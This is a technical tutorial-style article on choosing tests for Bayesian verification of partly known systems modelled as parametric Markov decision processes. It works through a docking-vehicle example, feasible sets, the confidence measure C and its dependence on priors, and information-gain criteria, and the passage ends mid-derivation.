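# Choosing which data to collect when verifying a learned system modelled as a Markov decision process

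## Verifying a partly known system with a limited number of tests

Verifying a system means establishing whether it meets a stated requirement. For systems with random behaviour, engineers write a probabilistic model and run a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely an unwanted outcome is. The calculation requires every probability in the model, but in practice some are unknown. For example, engineers have to run trials to learn how often a new gripper slips or how often a trained vision component misplaces an obstacle, and trials take time and sometimes damage hardware. Data-efficient verification combines the known part of the model with the results of a small number of tests. Choosing the tests is part of the problem, because some actions produce sound data that have no bearing on the requirement.

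Consider a small vehicle that has to dock at a charging station. Each docking attempt misses with an unknown probability $\theta_1$ and leaves the vehicle misaligned. A misaligned vehicle can retry, in which case it hits the station with an unknown probability $\theta_2$ and otherwise gets back to where it started. Or it can abort and wait for a tow, and long records of past tows put the chance of a collision there at 0.02. The requirement is that the probability of ever colliding be at most 0.05. There is money for ten runs of at most six steps each. (The layout borrows from a fruit-picking robot in the work of Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*. That robot positions itself, reaches for a fruit and, after a failed pick, either repositions or gives up.)

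Ten runs provide little data about $\theta_2$. If the true values are $\theta_1 = 0.2$ and $\theta_2 = 0.1$, ten runs that always retry after a miss contain two or three retries on average, so any conclusion about $\theta_2$ rests on two or three observations. If the runs abort after a miss instead, they contain no retries and therefore provide no observations for estimating $\theta_2$.

### The model

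*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as a finite set of states with an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available there. The docking vehicle has five states (approaching, misaligned, docked, towed and collided), and it has a choice of action only when misaligned.

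A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the whole history of a run. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. "Always retry" is memoryless, but "retry once, then abort" is not, because it depends on whether a retry has already happened. Fixing a strategy removes all choices and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which moves from state to state by chance alone. A question like "how likely is a collision?" has a single numerical answer only once the strategy is fixed.

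The tester works from traces, each of which records the states visited and the actions taken in one run. A trace of the vehicle might be: approaching, dock, misaligned, retry, approaching, dock, docked. It contains two docking attempts, one of which missed, and one retry without a collision. These counts matter more for learning $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ than the run's successful ending.

A parametric MDP is an MDP in which some transition probabilities are unknown parameters, collected in a vector $\theta$. Each value of $\theta$ gives one ordinary MDP, so the parametric model represents a family of candidate systems, which is assumed to include the real one. *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017) treats every probability without a parameter as exactly known. It also allows the unknown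 probabilities to be linearly related, in the form $k_0 + k_1\theta_1 + \dots + k_n\theta_n$ with known constants $k_i$. For example, if a second charging station uses the same camera and approach routine as the first, both can share $\theta_1$, and a test at one station then yields information about the other.

### The property and the feasible set

A property is a yes-or-no requirement on the system. The simplest kind, such as the vehicle's collision limit, concerns reachability, the probability of ever entering a given set of states. An "until" property concerns the probability that one condition holds until another comes true, and that the other eventually does. For example, the vehicle must avoid collisions until it docks, and it must eventually dock. Reachability is the special case in which the first condition is always true.

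The usual notation is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). It writes $F$ for "eventually" and $U$ for "until", and attaches a bound to a probability operator $P$:

$$P_{\le 0.05}(F\ \text{collided}) \quad\text{is the same as}\quad P_{\le 0.05}(\text{true}\ U\ \text{collided}).$$

A time limit is attached to the path operator. For example, `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]` means that the probability of more than five errors within the first 100 time units is below 0.1. The example comes from *Property specification*, a page of the manual for PRISM, another widely used model checker. Polgreen and colleagues consider only "until" properties without a time limit. *Bayes-Adaptive Planning for Data-Efficient Verification of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Wijesuriya and Abate, 2019) covers properties with and without a time limit.

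The feasible set is the set of all parameter values for which the system would satisfy the property. For the vehicle a few lines of algebra produce it. Let $x$ be the probability of ever colliding, starting from the approach, if the vehicle always retries. A collision requires a miss, and then either a collision in the retry or a safe return to the start, where the same probability $x$ applies again:

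$$x = \theta_1\bigl(\theta_2 + (1-\theta_2)\,x\bigr), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{\theta_1\theta_2}{1-\theta_1(1-\theta_2)}.$$

Requiring $x \le 0.05$ and rearranging gives

$$\theta_2 \le \frac{1-\theta_1}{19\,\theta_1}.$$

Aborting adds no further condition, since it leads to a collision with probability $0.02\,\theta_1$, which is at most 0.02. If docking misses 20% of the time, the property holds as long as retries collide in at most about 21% of cases. If docking misses half the time, that limit falls to about 5%. If docking misses at most 5% of the time, the property holds for any $\theta_2$.

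So neither parameter has its own pass threshold. How precisely the tester needs to know $\theta_2$ depends on the value of $\theta_1$, and a few early runs without a miss can make testing retries much less urgent.

### The verification loop

Polgreen and colleagues combine these ingredients into a procedure that starts by computing the feasible set, before any test takes place. In their implementation, PRISM computes the probability of the property as a rational function of the parameters (a ratio of polynomials, like the expression for $x$ above) and divides the parameter space into boxes, each marked as satisfying the property or not. Computing this function can be demanding. Volk and colleagues report that it is already very large for a board-game model with only 90 states, and they describe methods in Storm that classify regions of the parameter space without writing the function out.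 The feasible set only has to be computed once, because it depends on the model and the property, not on the data.

The procedure next uses the feasible set and the current beliefs about the parameters to pick the strategy for choosing actions that is predicted to affect the verdict most. The tester runs the system under that strategy for a batch of tests and records traces. The procedure then applies Bayes' rule to update the beliefs with the counts from the traces, and uses the updated beliefs to pick the next strategy. This cycle repeats until the data budget runs out.

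Suppose the vehicle's first five runs contain six docking attempts and one miss, followed by a retry without a collision. The belief about $\theta_1$ has shifted noticeably towards small values, but the belief about $\theta_2$ has barely changed because only one observation informs it. The remaining five runs start from these updated beliefs.

The final result is the confidence $C$, the posterior probability that the true parameters lie in the feasible set. A value near 1 means the property probably holds, a value near 0 means it probably doesn't, and 0.5 leaves the question undecided. $C$ depends on the tester's prior beliefs, unlike an error guarantee, which bounds how often a procedure gives the wrong verdict whatever the true parameters are.

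Wijesuriya and Abate keep the loop but change how the strategy is chosen. Polgreen and colleagues search among memoryless strategies, so within a batch the tester takes the same action every time the system returns to a given state. Wijesuriya and Abate allow strategies with memory, so the next action can depend on what the tester has already observed in the current run.

### Who controls the actions

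The tester picks the actions during testing, but in operation a user, a piece of control software, or perhaps a controller that nobody has written yet will pick them. The property therefore needs a rule for which strategies to consider.

The cautious rule is that it must hold for every strategy. Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, motivate this worst-case reading with a robot whose routes and operating modes may be up to a component with unknown or adversarial behaviour. For a property that sets an upper bound, the worst strategy is the one with the highest probability, so the comparison uses the supremum over all strategies. For a lower bound it uses the infimum:

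$$P_{\le b}(\varphi)\ \text{holds if}\ \sup_\pi \Pr{}^\pi(\varphi) \le b, \qquad P_{\ge b}(\varphi)\ \text{holds if}\ \inf_\pi \Pr{}^\pi(\varphi) \ge b.$$

Wijesuriya and Abate use this convention. The printed definition in Polgreen and colleagues' paper takes the minimum in every case, which is correct only for lower bounds. For the docking vehicle, taking the minimum would make every possible parameter value pass, because always aborting keeps the collision probability under 0.02 regardless of the effect of retries. The slip does not affect the experimental results in the 2017 paper, because those experiments concern a lower bound (the probability of completing a task must be at least 0.5).

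Wijesuriya and Abate thus treat actions pessimistically when they compute the feasible set, and then use the same actions freely to gather data. They say they take the pessimistic approach because they want every action available for learning, and they note that other trade-offs are possible.

One alternative is to judge a single given policy (the reinforcement-learning term for a strategy). If the vehicle will ship with software that always aborts after a miss, its collision probability is $0.02\,\theta_1$, and we know the property holds before running any tests. Under the worst-case reading, we may still not know whether it holds for the same vehicle after the same ten runs.

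The probabilities can also differ considerably between policies in larger models. Volk and colleagues analyse a cooperative children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A policy that maximises the chance of winning collects all the cherries with probability 0.77, while the best policy for cherries does so with probability 0.91. A requirement that this probability be at least 0.8 therefore fails under the worst-case reading, because the first policy violates it, but holds if it is enough for some policy to achieve it. Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020) use the second reading in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, where they sample an MDP to check whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a required probability. Checking whether such a policy exists is natural when designing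 a controller, but a poor way to certify a system that others will operate.

A tester can verify one policy using data collected under another. For example, a controller that retries once and then aborts depends on $\theta_2$, and a tester who can override it and keep retrying will see more retries per run than the controller would produce. If the tester cannot override the controller, they can choose only how many runs to make and possibly where to start them.

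### Learned models and learned policies

In some work, the "learned" part is the model of the environment, which is built from data. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) study systems whose controller and physics they know but whose neural vision component they can only observe. They use recorded runs to build an MDP with a range in place of each uncertain probability, and verify that MDP. They then collect data in a new environment and compute the Bayesian probability that it falls within the earlier ranges. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar idea for language-model agents, with states that capture information such as the agent's memory and tool-call history. ProbGuard, one of the tools it covers, learns a Markov chain from recorded traces and issues safety warnings with statistical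 bounds.

In other work, the policy is learned and the environment is known. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, let a language model choose the actions in a fully specified MDP, such as one in which a taxi must not run out of fuel. Their tool describes each reachable state to the model in words, reads off the chosen action, and explores only the states that action can lead to. Fixed random seeds make the answers repeatable, so the result is an ordinary Markov chain that Storm can check exactly. The method needs no statistical estimates because the environment is fully known.

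An MDP property about whether the system ever reaches a failure is also stronger than a check of single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which checks whether a policy picks an unsafe action in a given situation, from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and environment together over time. A policy can pass every step-wise check and still become unsafe as small errors add up over a long run.

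Both senses apply when a trained policy runs in an environment with unknown probabilities. If the policy is fixed and its choice in each state can be determined, it turns the parametric MDP into a parametric Markov chain. The loop of Polgreen and colleagues still applies, but the property is checked for the given policy instead of the worst case.

### Neighbouring tasks

Statistical model checking is the most closely related method. In its classical form, the analyst simulates many complete runs of a Markov chain, checks each against the property and draws a conclusion from the share that satisfy it. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that analysts usually do this for speed, because the model is known but too large to solve and simulating it takes little compute. For MDPs, they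 use simulation because they don't know the transition probabilities. These systems are often expensive to run, so the aim is to use few samples.

Polgreen and colleagues stress that run-by-run checking, unlike the Bayesian loop, needs runs long enough to show whether the property came true. A docking run that stops in the misaligned state is inconclusive for that purpose, but it still adds one count to the evidence on $\theta_1$. They also state that statistical model checking for systems with actions handles only properties with a time limit, but Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues had already extended it to properties without one in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014). The two approaches have since become more similar. Kueffner and colleagues estimate individual transition probabilities and choose actions adaptively, much as the Bayesian loop does.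 The loop still differs in that it exploits known relations between parameters, starts from a prior belief, and reports a confidence, whereas Kueffner and colleagues report a value with an error guarantee.

Another related problem is learning the whole model. An active learner that aims for an accurate MDP collects data wherever its estimates are most uncertain, including in parts of the model that cannot affect whether the property holds. In the small model that Polgreen and colleagues use for their experiments, one of the two parameters has no influence on the property. A model learner would still run tests to estimate that parameter, which a verifier should not do.

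Falsification is the search for a single run that breaks a rule. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and Kavraki (2024) try to find such a run for an obstacle-avoiding car under a neural controller, using fewer test inputs than sampling one by one would take. One crash proves that the car breaks a rule like "the car never hits anything", but it is only weak evidence that the car breaks a rule like "collisions have probability at most 0.05", since a car that satisfies this second rule may still crash in one of ten runs. An unsuccessful search does not prove safety either. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) accordingly lists estimating failure probability as a separate objective from falsification.

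Bao and colleagues also choose which query to make next when verifying an MDP, but their MDP is completely known and the demanding step is computation. Each query assigns weights to several kinds of failure and uses a solver to compute an upper bound on the weighted failure probability over all strategies. Together, the bounds narrow the region of possible failure probabilities until it fits inside the safe region or a violation is found. Repeating a query would give the same certified bound, whereas a test of a physical system gives one random outcome, and the tester has to repeat it to estimate a probability.

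### What the tester has access to

How much choice a tester really has depends on how the system can be sampled. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three arrangements in the literature.

The least restrictive kind of access lets the tester sample any state-action pair directly. The tester can then place the vehicle in the misaligned position and use all ten tests for retries, which gives ten observations of $\theta_2$ instead of the two or three that runs from the start would give. Simulators often make this easy. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) sets out a plan for testing a trained vehicle in simulation, with 500 random trials and another 250 that start the vehicle between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from an obstacle. The plan fixes the number of extra trials in advance rather than basing it on the results of earlier ones.

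More often the tester can only run the system from its initial state, choose actions along the way and reset it afterwards. Polgreen and colleagues collect their data as traces from such runs, as do Wijesuriya and Abate. Rarely visited parts of the system take more testing to learn about because the tester has to reach them first, and an action early in the run can be worth taking solely because of where it leads.

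In the third arrangement, the tester has only a fixed data set of past runs. The tester can still compute a confidence from it, but cannot choose actions. Kueffner and colleagues note that bounds computed from such a data set can be valid but too far apart to be useful. To reach a required precision, the tester needs more batches of data from a source that keeps trying every transition.

All three arrangements assume that the tester can see which state the system is in. A parametric MDP normally also assumes that the tester has a complete list of the possible transitions. This is a substantive assumption because, as *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows, a single rare transition can stay hidden for arbitrarily long. Even with a complete list, past data may contain no information about the one parameter that matters. For example, if a fleet of docking vehicles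 always aborts after a miss, ten years of logs could give an estimate of $\theta_1$ accurate to several decimal places but contain no observations of $\theta_2$.

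## How test counts become a confidence that the property holds

Suppose the docking vehicle's miss probability $\theta_1$ is estimated at 0.2 from a fleet's logs, and the logs contain no retries, so they provide no data on $\theta_2$. The collision limit then holds if $\theta_2$ is at most about 0.21. A tester who starts with a uniform prior on $\theta_2$ gets a confidence $C$ of 0.21, and would get the same number from ten times as many such logs. Because $C$ combines observed counts with prior belief, its size alone does not show how much testing was done. Calculating $C$ requires the feasible set and a probability distribution over the parameters.

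### Computing the feasible set

Computing the feasible set is usually called parameter synthesis. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) notes that the rational function a model checker returns for a parametric Markov chain reduces to a polynomial if the chain has no cycles. The vehicle's function has a denominator because a safe retry leads back to the start.

Actions complicate the function, because the best or worst strategy can change with the parameters. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, give the example of a cloud service that responds to a fault either by repairing locally or by migrating to a backup. With two parameters $p$ and $q$, the probability of recovery is

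$$\frac{pq}{1-p^2+p^2q}\ \text{with repair}, \qquad \frac{p^2(1-q)}{1-pq+p^2q}\ \text{with migration}.$$

At $p=0.7$ and $q=0.4$ repair is better (0.40 against 0.32), but at $q=0.2$ migration is better (0.41 against 0.23). The highest achievable probability therefore follows different formulas in different regions of the parameter space. An exact tool has to find all the formulas and the borders between their regions.

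Storm can avoid the formulas by working with boxes of parameter values. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this method for Markov chains. Storm replaces each parametric probability with the range it can take inside the box, then computes the highest probability of the outcome that those ranges allow. If this is within the limit, the property holds throughout the box. Otherwise Storm splits the box and tries again. In the paper's running example, the outcome has probability $p(1-p)q$, with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.6 and 0.7, and the limit is 0.2. The true maximum is 0.175, but the ranges allow 0.294 because $p$ can be 0.6 in one step and 0.3 in the next. Storm needs at least six boxes to confirm the property. For a parametric MDP, Storm instead solves a two-player game in which one player picks the actions and the other picks the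 parameter values.

The 2025 work improves the method by merging steps that use the same parameter before forming the ranges, so one box is enough for the running example. On one benchmark, whose structure suits merging, the new version handles 100 parameters in two seconds, while the version without merging exceeds its 60-minute limit at five. In general, the problem is about as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) reports that tools of this exact kind rarely get beyond dozens of parameters.

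Other recent work covers more kinds of models. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) covers systems that also have random waiting times, and most of its single-region checks finish within a second. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) extends synthesis to MDPs with infinitely many states. It also defines an approximate version of the task, in which the tool may leave a chosen fraction of the parameter volume unclassified.

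A cheaper option is to run an ordinary model checker at sampled parameter values and fit a polynomial to the results. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, use a known bound on the number of samples $\ell$ for a polynomial with $m$ coefficients:

$$\ell \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + m + 1\Bigr).$$

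With confidence $1-\eta$, the polynomial's error then exceeds a computed margin on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the parameter space. A quadratic in two parameters with $\varepsilon=\eta=0.05$ takes 400 model-checking runs. The plain fit overfitted, so the experiments used a regularised fit, which lacks this guarantee, and the resulting regions were checked against new exact runs.

Another limitation for a tester who wants $C$ is that the certificate weights the parameter space by the distribution that supplied the samples. If that was the prior, the polynomial may be inaccurate in the small region where the data later concentrate the probability. Running the model checker directly at values drawn from the current posterior avoids this, but requires new runs after every batch of tests.

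### From counts to a posterior

The usual prior for a single unknown probability is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. If the traces contain $s$ transitions with probability $\theta$ and $f$ transitions in which the alternative with probability $1-\theta$ occurred, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $\theta^s(1-\theta)^f$, so

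$$\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(\alpha+s,\ \beta+f).$$

The vehicle's first five runs contained six docking attempts, one of which missed, and one retry, which did not cause a collision. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(2, 6) for $\theta_1$ and Beta(1, 2) for $\theta_2$. When an action has more than two possible outcomes, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta, with one count per outcome.

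Gerasimou and Zhao describe the prior by its mean $p_0$ and its strength $n_0=\alpha+\beta$, which acts like a number of earlier observations. After $n=s+f$ real observations the posterior mean is

$$\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,p_0 + \frac{n}{n_0+n}\cdot\frac{s}{n}.$$

For $\theta_1$ the uniform prior has strength 2, so after six attempts it still carries a quarter of the weight.

The tester can choose actions based on earlier results without invalidating this update. The probability of a trace is the product of the transition probabilities and the probabilities with which the tester picked each action. These action probabilities depend on the data so far but not on the unknown $\theta$, so they cancel out of Bayes' rule.

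### Shared and linearly related parameters

If several transitions have the same parameter, the tester adds up their counts, which is called parameter tying. Suppose both charging stations share $\theta_1$, and the traces contain one miss in six attempts at the first and two in nine at the second. Together that makes three misses in fifteen attempts, which updates a uniform prior to Beta(4, 13). *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) applies the same idea to whole expressions, counting all occurrences of the same polynomial together.

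Pooling no longer works if the expressions are related but not identical. Say the second station has a worn floor marking, so that docking there misses with probability $0.1+0.6\,\theta_1$. A miss may now be due to the marking alone, in which case it contains no information about $\theta_1$. Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2016), in *Data-Efficient Bayesian Verification of Parametric Markov Chains*, deal with this by expanding the model with hidden states, in two operations:

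- Transition splitting separates the terms of the sum. The miss becomes two hidden transitions, one with probability 0.1 and one with probability $0.6\,\theta_1$, which both end in the misaligned state.
- State splitting separates the constant from the parameter. The vehicle moves with probability 0.6 to a hidden state, and from there misses with probability $\theta_1$ or docks with probability $1-\theta_1$. With the remaining probability of 0.3 it docks directly.

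Polgreen and colleagues prove that these two operations turn any linearly parameterised chain into one that contains only constants, single parameters and their complements. The traces do not show which hidden route the vehicle took, so the counts for each route are random. If $\theta_1$ were 0.2, a miss at the worn station would come from the $\theta_1$ route with probability $0.12/0.22\approx0.55$. The algorithm draws a possible set of hidden counts, draws parameter values from the corresponding Beta distributions, and repeats. Averaging over many draws gives the posterior.

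Anyone implementing this from the 2017 paper on MDPs should correct one formula. Suppose a transition has probability $k\theta$, so that the alternative outcome can arise directly, with probability $1-k$, or through the hidden state, with probability $k(1-\theta)$. The direct route's share is therefore

$$\frac{1-k}{(1-k)+k(1-\theta)}.$$

Polgreen and colleagues print the denominator without the second $k$. For $k=\theta=0.5$, their formula gives a share of 0.50 instead of 0.67. The omission also attributes too many observations to the parameter.

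Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, avoid hidden counts. They compute an interval $[l,u]$ for each distinct transition probability and turn it into a constraint on the parameters, such as $l\le 0.1+0.6\,\theta_1\le u$. Together, the constraints define a region of plausible parameter values rather than a posterior distribution. Their benchmarks reach 1.7 million states with six parameters.

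### The confidence formula

Written as an integral over the feasible set $\Theta_\varphi$, with $D$ for the data, the confidence is

$$C = \Pr(\theta\in\Theta_\varphi \mid D) = \int_{\Theta_\varphi} \prod_i p(\theta_i\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

The product inside the integral is valid when the parameters have independent priors and each observation informs only one of them. When the counts are hidden, the joint posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$ replaces it.

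The main example in the 2017 paper has one parameter that matters, with feasible set $[0.369, 0.75]$. Under a uniform prior, $C$ before any test is the length of that interval, 0.381. Suppose seven of ten observations are successes, where "success" only means that the transition with probability $\theta$ occurred. The posterior is then Beta(8, 4), with 1.7% of its probability below 0.369 and 28.7% above 0.75. $C$ is the remainder, about 0.70.

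The docking vehicle has two parameters and a curved feasible set, $\theta_2\le(1-\theta_1)/(19\,\theta_1)$. Uniform priors give a confidence of $C=0.16$ before any test. After the first five runs, the posteriors are Beta(2, 6) and Beta(1, 2), and integrating them over the same set gives $C=0.40$.

Polgreen and colleagues say that the integral equals the product of separate confidences, one for each parameter. This is correct only if the feasible set is a box, meaning that each parameter has its own range of acceptable values whatever the others are. For the docking vehicle, every value of $\theta_1$ is acceptable for some $\theta_2$, and every value of $\theta_2$ for some $\theta_1$. Both separate confidences are therefore 1, and so is their product, whereas $C$ is 0.40. The error does not affect their experiment, where the feasible set is a single interval.

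The multiplication does work within each box of a region map. With independent posteriors, a tester can calculate the probability of each box as a product and add up the boxes marked true. Unclassified boxes leave a gap:

$$\Pr(\text{true boxes}\mid D)\ \le\ C\ \le\ 1-\Pr(\text{false boxes}\mid D).$$

The gap can be large even when the unclassified volume is small. An unclassified strip from 0.364 to 0.374 covers 1% of the parameter range, but after 10,000 observations with a success rate of 0.369, it contains about 70% of the posterior probability.

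Both Oxford papers on MDPs, by Polgreen and colleagues and by Wijesuriya and Abate, estimate $C$ by Monte Carlo integration. This means drawing $N$ parameter vectors from the posterior and using the share that falls in the feasible set as the estimate. The standard error is $\sqrt{C(1-C)/N}$, or about 0.005 for $C=0.7$ and 10,000 draws. More draws reduce this numerical error without further tests, but they add no information about the system.

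### Why C does not drift on average

Before taking an action $a$, the tester can predict how likely each result $y$ is and what $C$ would be afterwards. The average of those future values equals the present one:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{next}}\mid D,a] &= \sum_y \Pr(y\mid D,a)\,\Pr(\theta\in\Theta_\varphi\mid D,a,y)\\
&= \sum_y \Pr(\theta\in\Theta_\varphi,\ y\mid D,a)\\
&= \Pr(\theta\in\Theta_\varphi\mid D) = C.
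\end{aligned}$$

The second line is the definition of conditional probability. The third line sums over all possible results and uses the fact that choosing an action alone gives no information about $\theta$. The same argument applies to a batch of tests under any strategy.

Under the Beta(8, 4) posterior, the predicted probability of another success is $8/12$. A success would lower $C$ from 0.696 to 0.640, because the estimate is already close to the upper edge at 0.75. A failure would raise $C$ to 0.807. The expected value of $C$ after the next test is $\tfrac23\cdot0.640+\tfrac13\cdot0.807=0.696$, the same as its current value.

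No action is expected to raise $C$, so a tester cannot choose between actions on that basis. Actions do differ in how far they are likely to move $C$ in either direction.

The balance holds under the tester's current beliefs, not under the true parameter. If $\theta$ is 0.5, which satisfies the property, the next observation raises $C$ to 0.724 on average. If $\theta$ is 0.9, which violates it, the next observation lowers $C$ to 0.657 on average. $C$ approaches 1 if the true value is inside the feasible set and 0 if it is outside, as long as the prior excludes no values near the truth and the tester keeps collecting observations for every relevant parameter.

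### True values at the edge of the feasible set

Neither limit applies when the true value is exactly at the edge. With $\theta=0.369$, the posterior peaks near 0.369 and about half of it lies on each side. Polgreen and colleagues gave this explanation in 2016 for why $C$ is about 0.5 there. The explanation is right on average, but a single series of tests can give a $C$ almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

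In 100 observations at $\theta=0.369$, the expected number of successes is 37, with a standard deviation of about 5. Counts of 32, 37 and 42 would therefore not be unusual, but with a uniform prior they give $C$ values of 0.16, 0.52 and 0.86 respectively.

More data do not settle the matter. For a large number of observations $n$ with observed success rate $\hat\theta$,

$$C \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\theta-0.369}{\sqrt{0.369\cdot0.631/n}}\right),$$

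where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the true value is 0.369, the fraction in brackets is itself approximately standard normal whatever $n$ is, so all values of $C$ between 0 and 1 are about equally likely. What changes is the sensitivity. With 10,000 observations, moving the success rate from 36.4% to 37.4% takes $C$ from about 0.15 to 0.85. Polgreen and colleagues describe the same effect as a tall, thin posterior in which a small shift of the peak moves much of the probability across the edge, and their simulated errors are accordingly high near 0.369.

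A value of $C$ around 0.5 can therefore mean that the tester has few data or that the system is close to the limit. The tester can distinguish the two cases by the width of the posterior. In the second case, the tester needs many more observations, because the number required grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the limit.

### C is not a confidence interval

$C$ is a percentage calculated from the data for a fixed range, the feasible set, whereas a 95% confidence interval is a range calculated for a fixed percentage. Seven successes in ten give a standard exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.93. This extends past both edges of the feasible set, $[0.369, 0.75]$, so a tester who requires the whole interval to lie inside that set has no verdict yet, although the same data give $C=0.70$.

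The guarantees also differ. The interval procedure captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever that value is. Schnitzer and colleagues construct their parameter region to give the same kind of guarantee, at 99.9% in their experiments. A $C$ of 0.95 instead means that if the prior correctly described a population of systems, 95% of the systems that produced such data would satisfy the property. It does not limit the error rate for one particular system. Under the uniform distribution described above, a system whose true value is just below 0.369 gives a $C$ over 0.95 in about one experiment in twenty, even with very large samples.

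Their region can also be empty, when no parameter value is compatible with all the intervals at once. If the model is right, this happens with probability at most $\delta$ (0.001 at the 99.9% level), so an empty region is evidence against the model. $C$ cannot provide this kind of evidence, because Bayes' rule always assigns a total probability of 1 to the parameter values in the model, even if all of them fit the data badly.

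### How much depends on the prior

With few tests, the choice of prior greatly affects the confidence. The table compares the uniform prior with two priors of strength 10, one centred on 0.5 and one on 0.9, for the feasible set $[0.369, 0.75]$.

| Prior | $C$ before testing | $C$ after 7 successes in 10 | $C$ after 70 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), mean 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
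| Beta(5, 5), mean 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Beta(9, 1), mean 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.77 |

After ten observations, the three testers disagree about whether the property probably holds. After a hundred, they agree, but requiring a confidence of 0.9 would still lead to different decisions depending on which tester's confidence is used.

The confidences differ mostly because the priors start from different values of $C$. The first ten observations multiply the odds, $C/(1-C)$, by 3.7 under the uniform prior, 3.2 under Beta(5, 5) and 4.4 under Beta(9, 1). Reporting this factor alongside $C$ shows readers roughly how much the tests contributed and lets them apply it to their own prior odds.

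A uniform prior can also favour one verdict before testing begins, because treating all parameter values alike doesn't make the property equally likely to hold or fail. The docking vehicle starts with a confidence of 0.16, so its first tests have to overcome odds of about five to one against the property, even though nobody chose those odds deliberately.

Gerasimou and Zhao argue that experts often cannot state a sensible prior for a single transition but do know how the whole system has performed, for example that about 80% of 200 earlier missions succeeded. Their tool, EPIK, searches for parameter distributions that reproduce such figures and can be used as priors. $C$ then reflects real experience, but a system-level figure rarely determines the parameters uniquely. If the docking vehicle always retries, an overall collision probability of 0.02 is consistent with both $\theta_1=0.2$, $\theta_2\approx0.08$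 and $\theta_1=0.5$, $\theta_2\approx0.02$.

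## What one more observation is worth

The possible future values of $C$ always average to its current value, so tests differ only in how widely they spread those values. After the docking vehicle's first five runs, $C$ is 0.40, and the next observation can be a docking attempt or, if the vehicle is misaligned, a retry.

| Next observation | Result | Predicted probability | $C$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
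| Docking attempt | miss | 0.25 | 0.265 |
| Docking attempt | docks | 0.75 | 0.446 |
| Retry | collision | 0.33 | 0.207 |
| Retry | no collision | 0.67 | 0.497 |

The retry spreads $C$ further, which suggests it is the better test. To compare tests in general, the tester needs a rule that turns each spread into a single number. The published rules can disagree, and one of them sometimes gives a higher score to a test that is irrelevant to the property.

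### Learning the parameters or learning the answer

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by the information it is likely to provide. He had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Information here means a fall in entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $p$, the entropy is

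$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and 0 when the answer is certain. Let $H$ be the corresponding quantity for a belief about the parameters. The expected information gain about the parameters from an action $a$ is then

$$I_\theta(a)=H(\theta\mid D)-\sum_y \Pr(y\mid D,a)\,H(\theta\mid D,a,y).$$

A single surprising result can raise the entropy, but Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in the review *Optimal experimental design*, note that the average over results never does. They also give an equivalent form that is easier to calculate. For one transition with unknown probability $\theta$ and current mean $m$, it becomes

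$$I_\theta = h(m)-\mathbb{E}[h(\theta)].$$

The first term is the tester's uncertainty about the next result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if $\theta$ were known, which testing cannot remove. Under a uniform belief, the difference is $1-0.721=0.279$ bits.

The same definition applies to the yes-or-no answer. Write $C_{a,y}$ for the confidence after action $a$ and result $y$. The expected information gain about the answer is

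$$I_{\text{answer}}(a)=h(C)-\sum_y \Pr(y\mid D,a)\,h(C_{a,y}).$$

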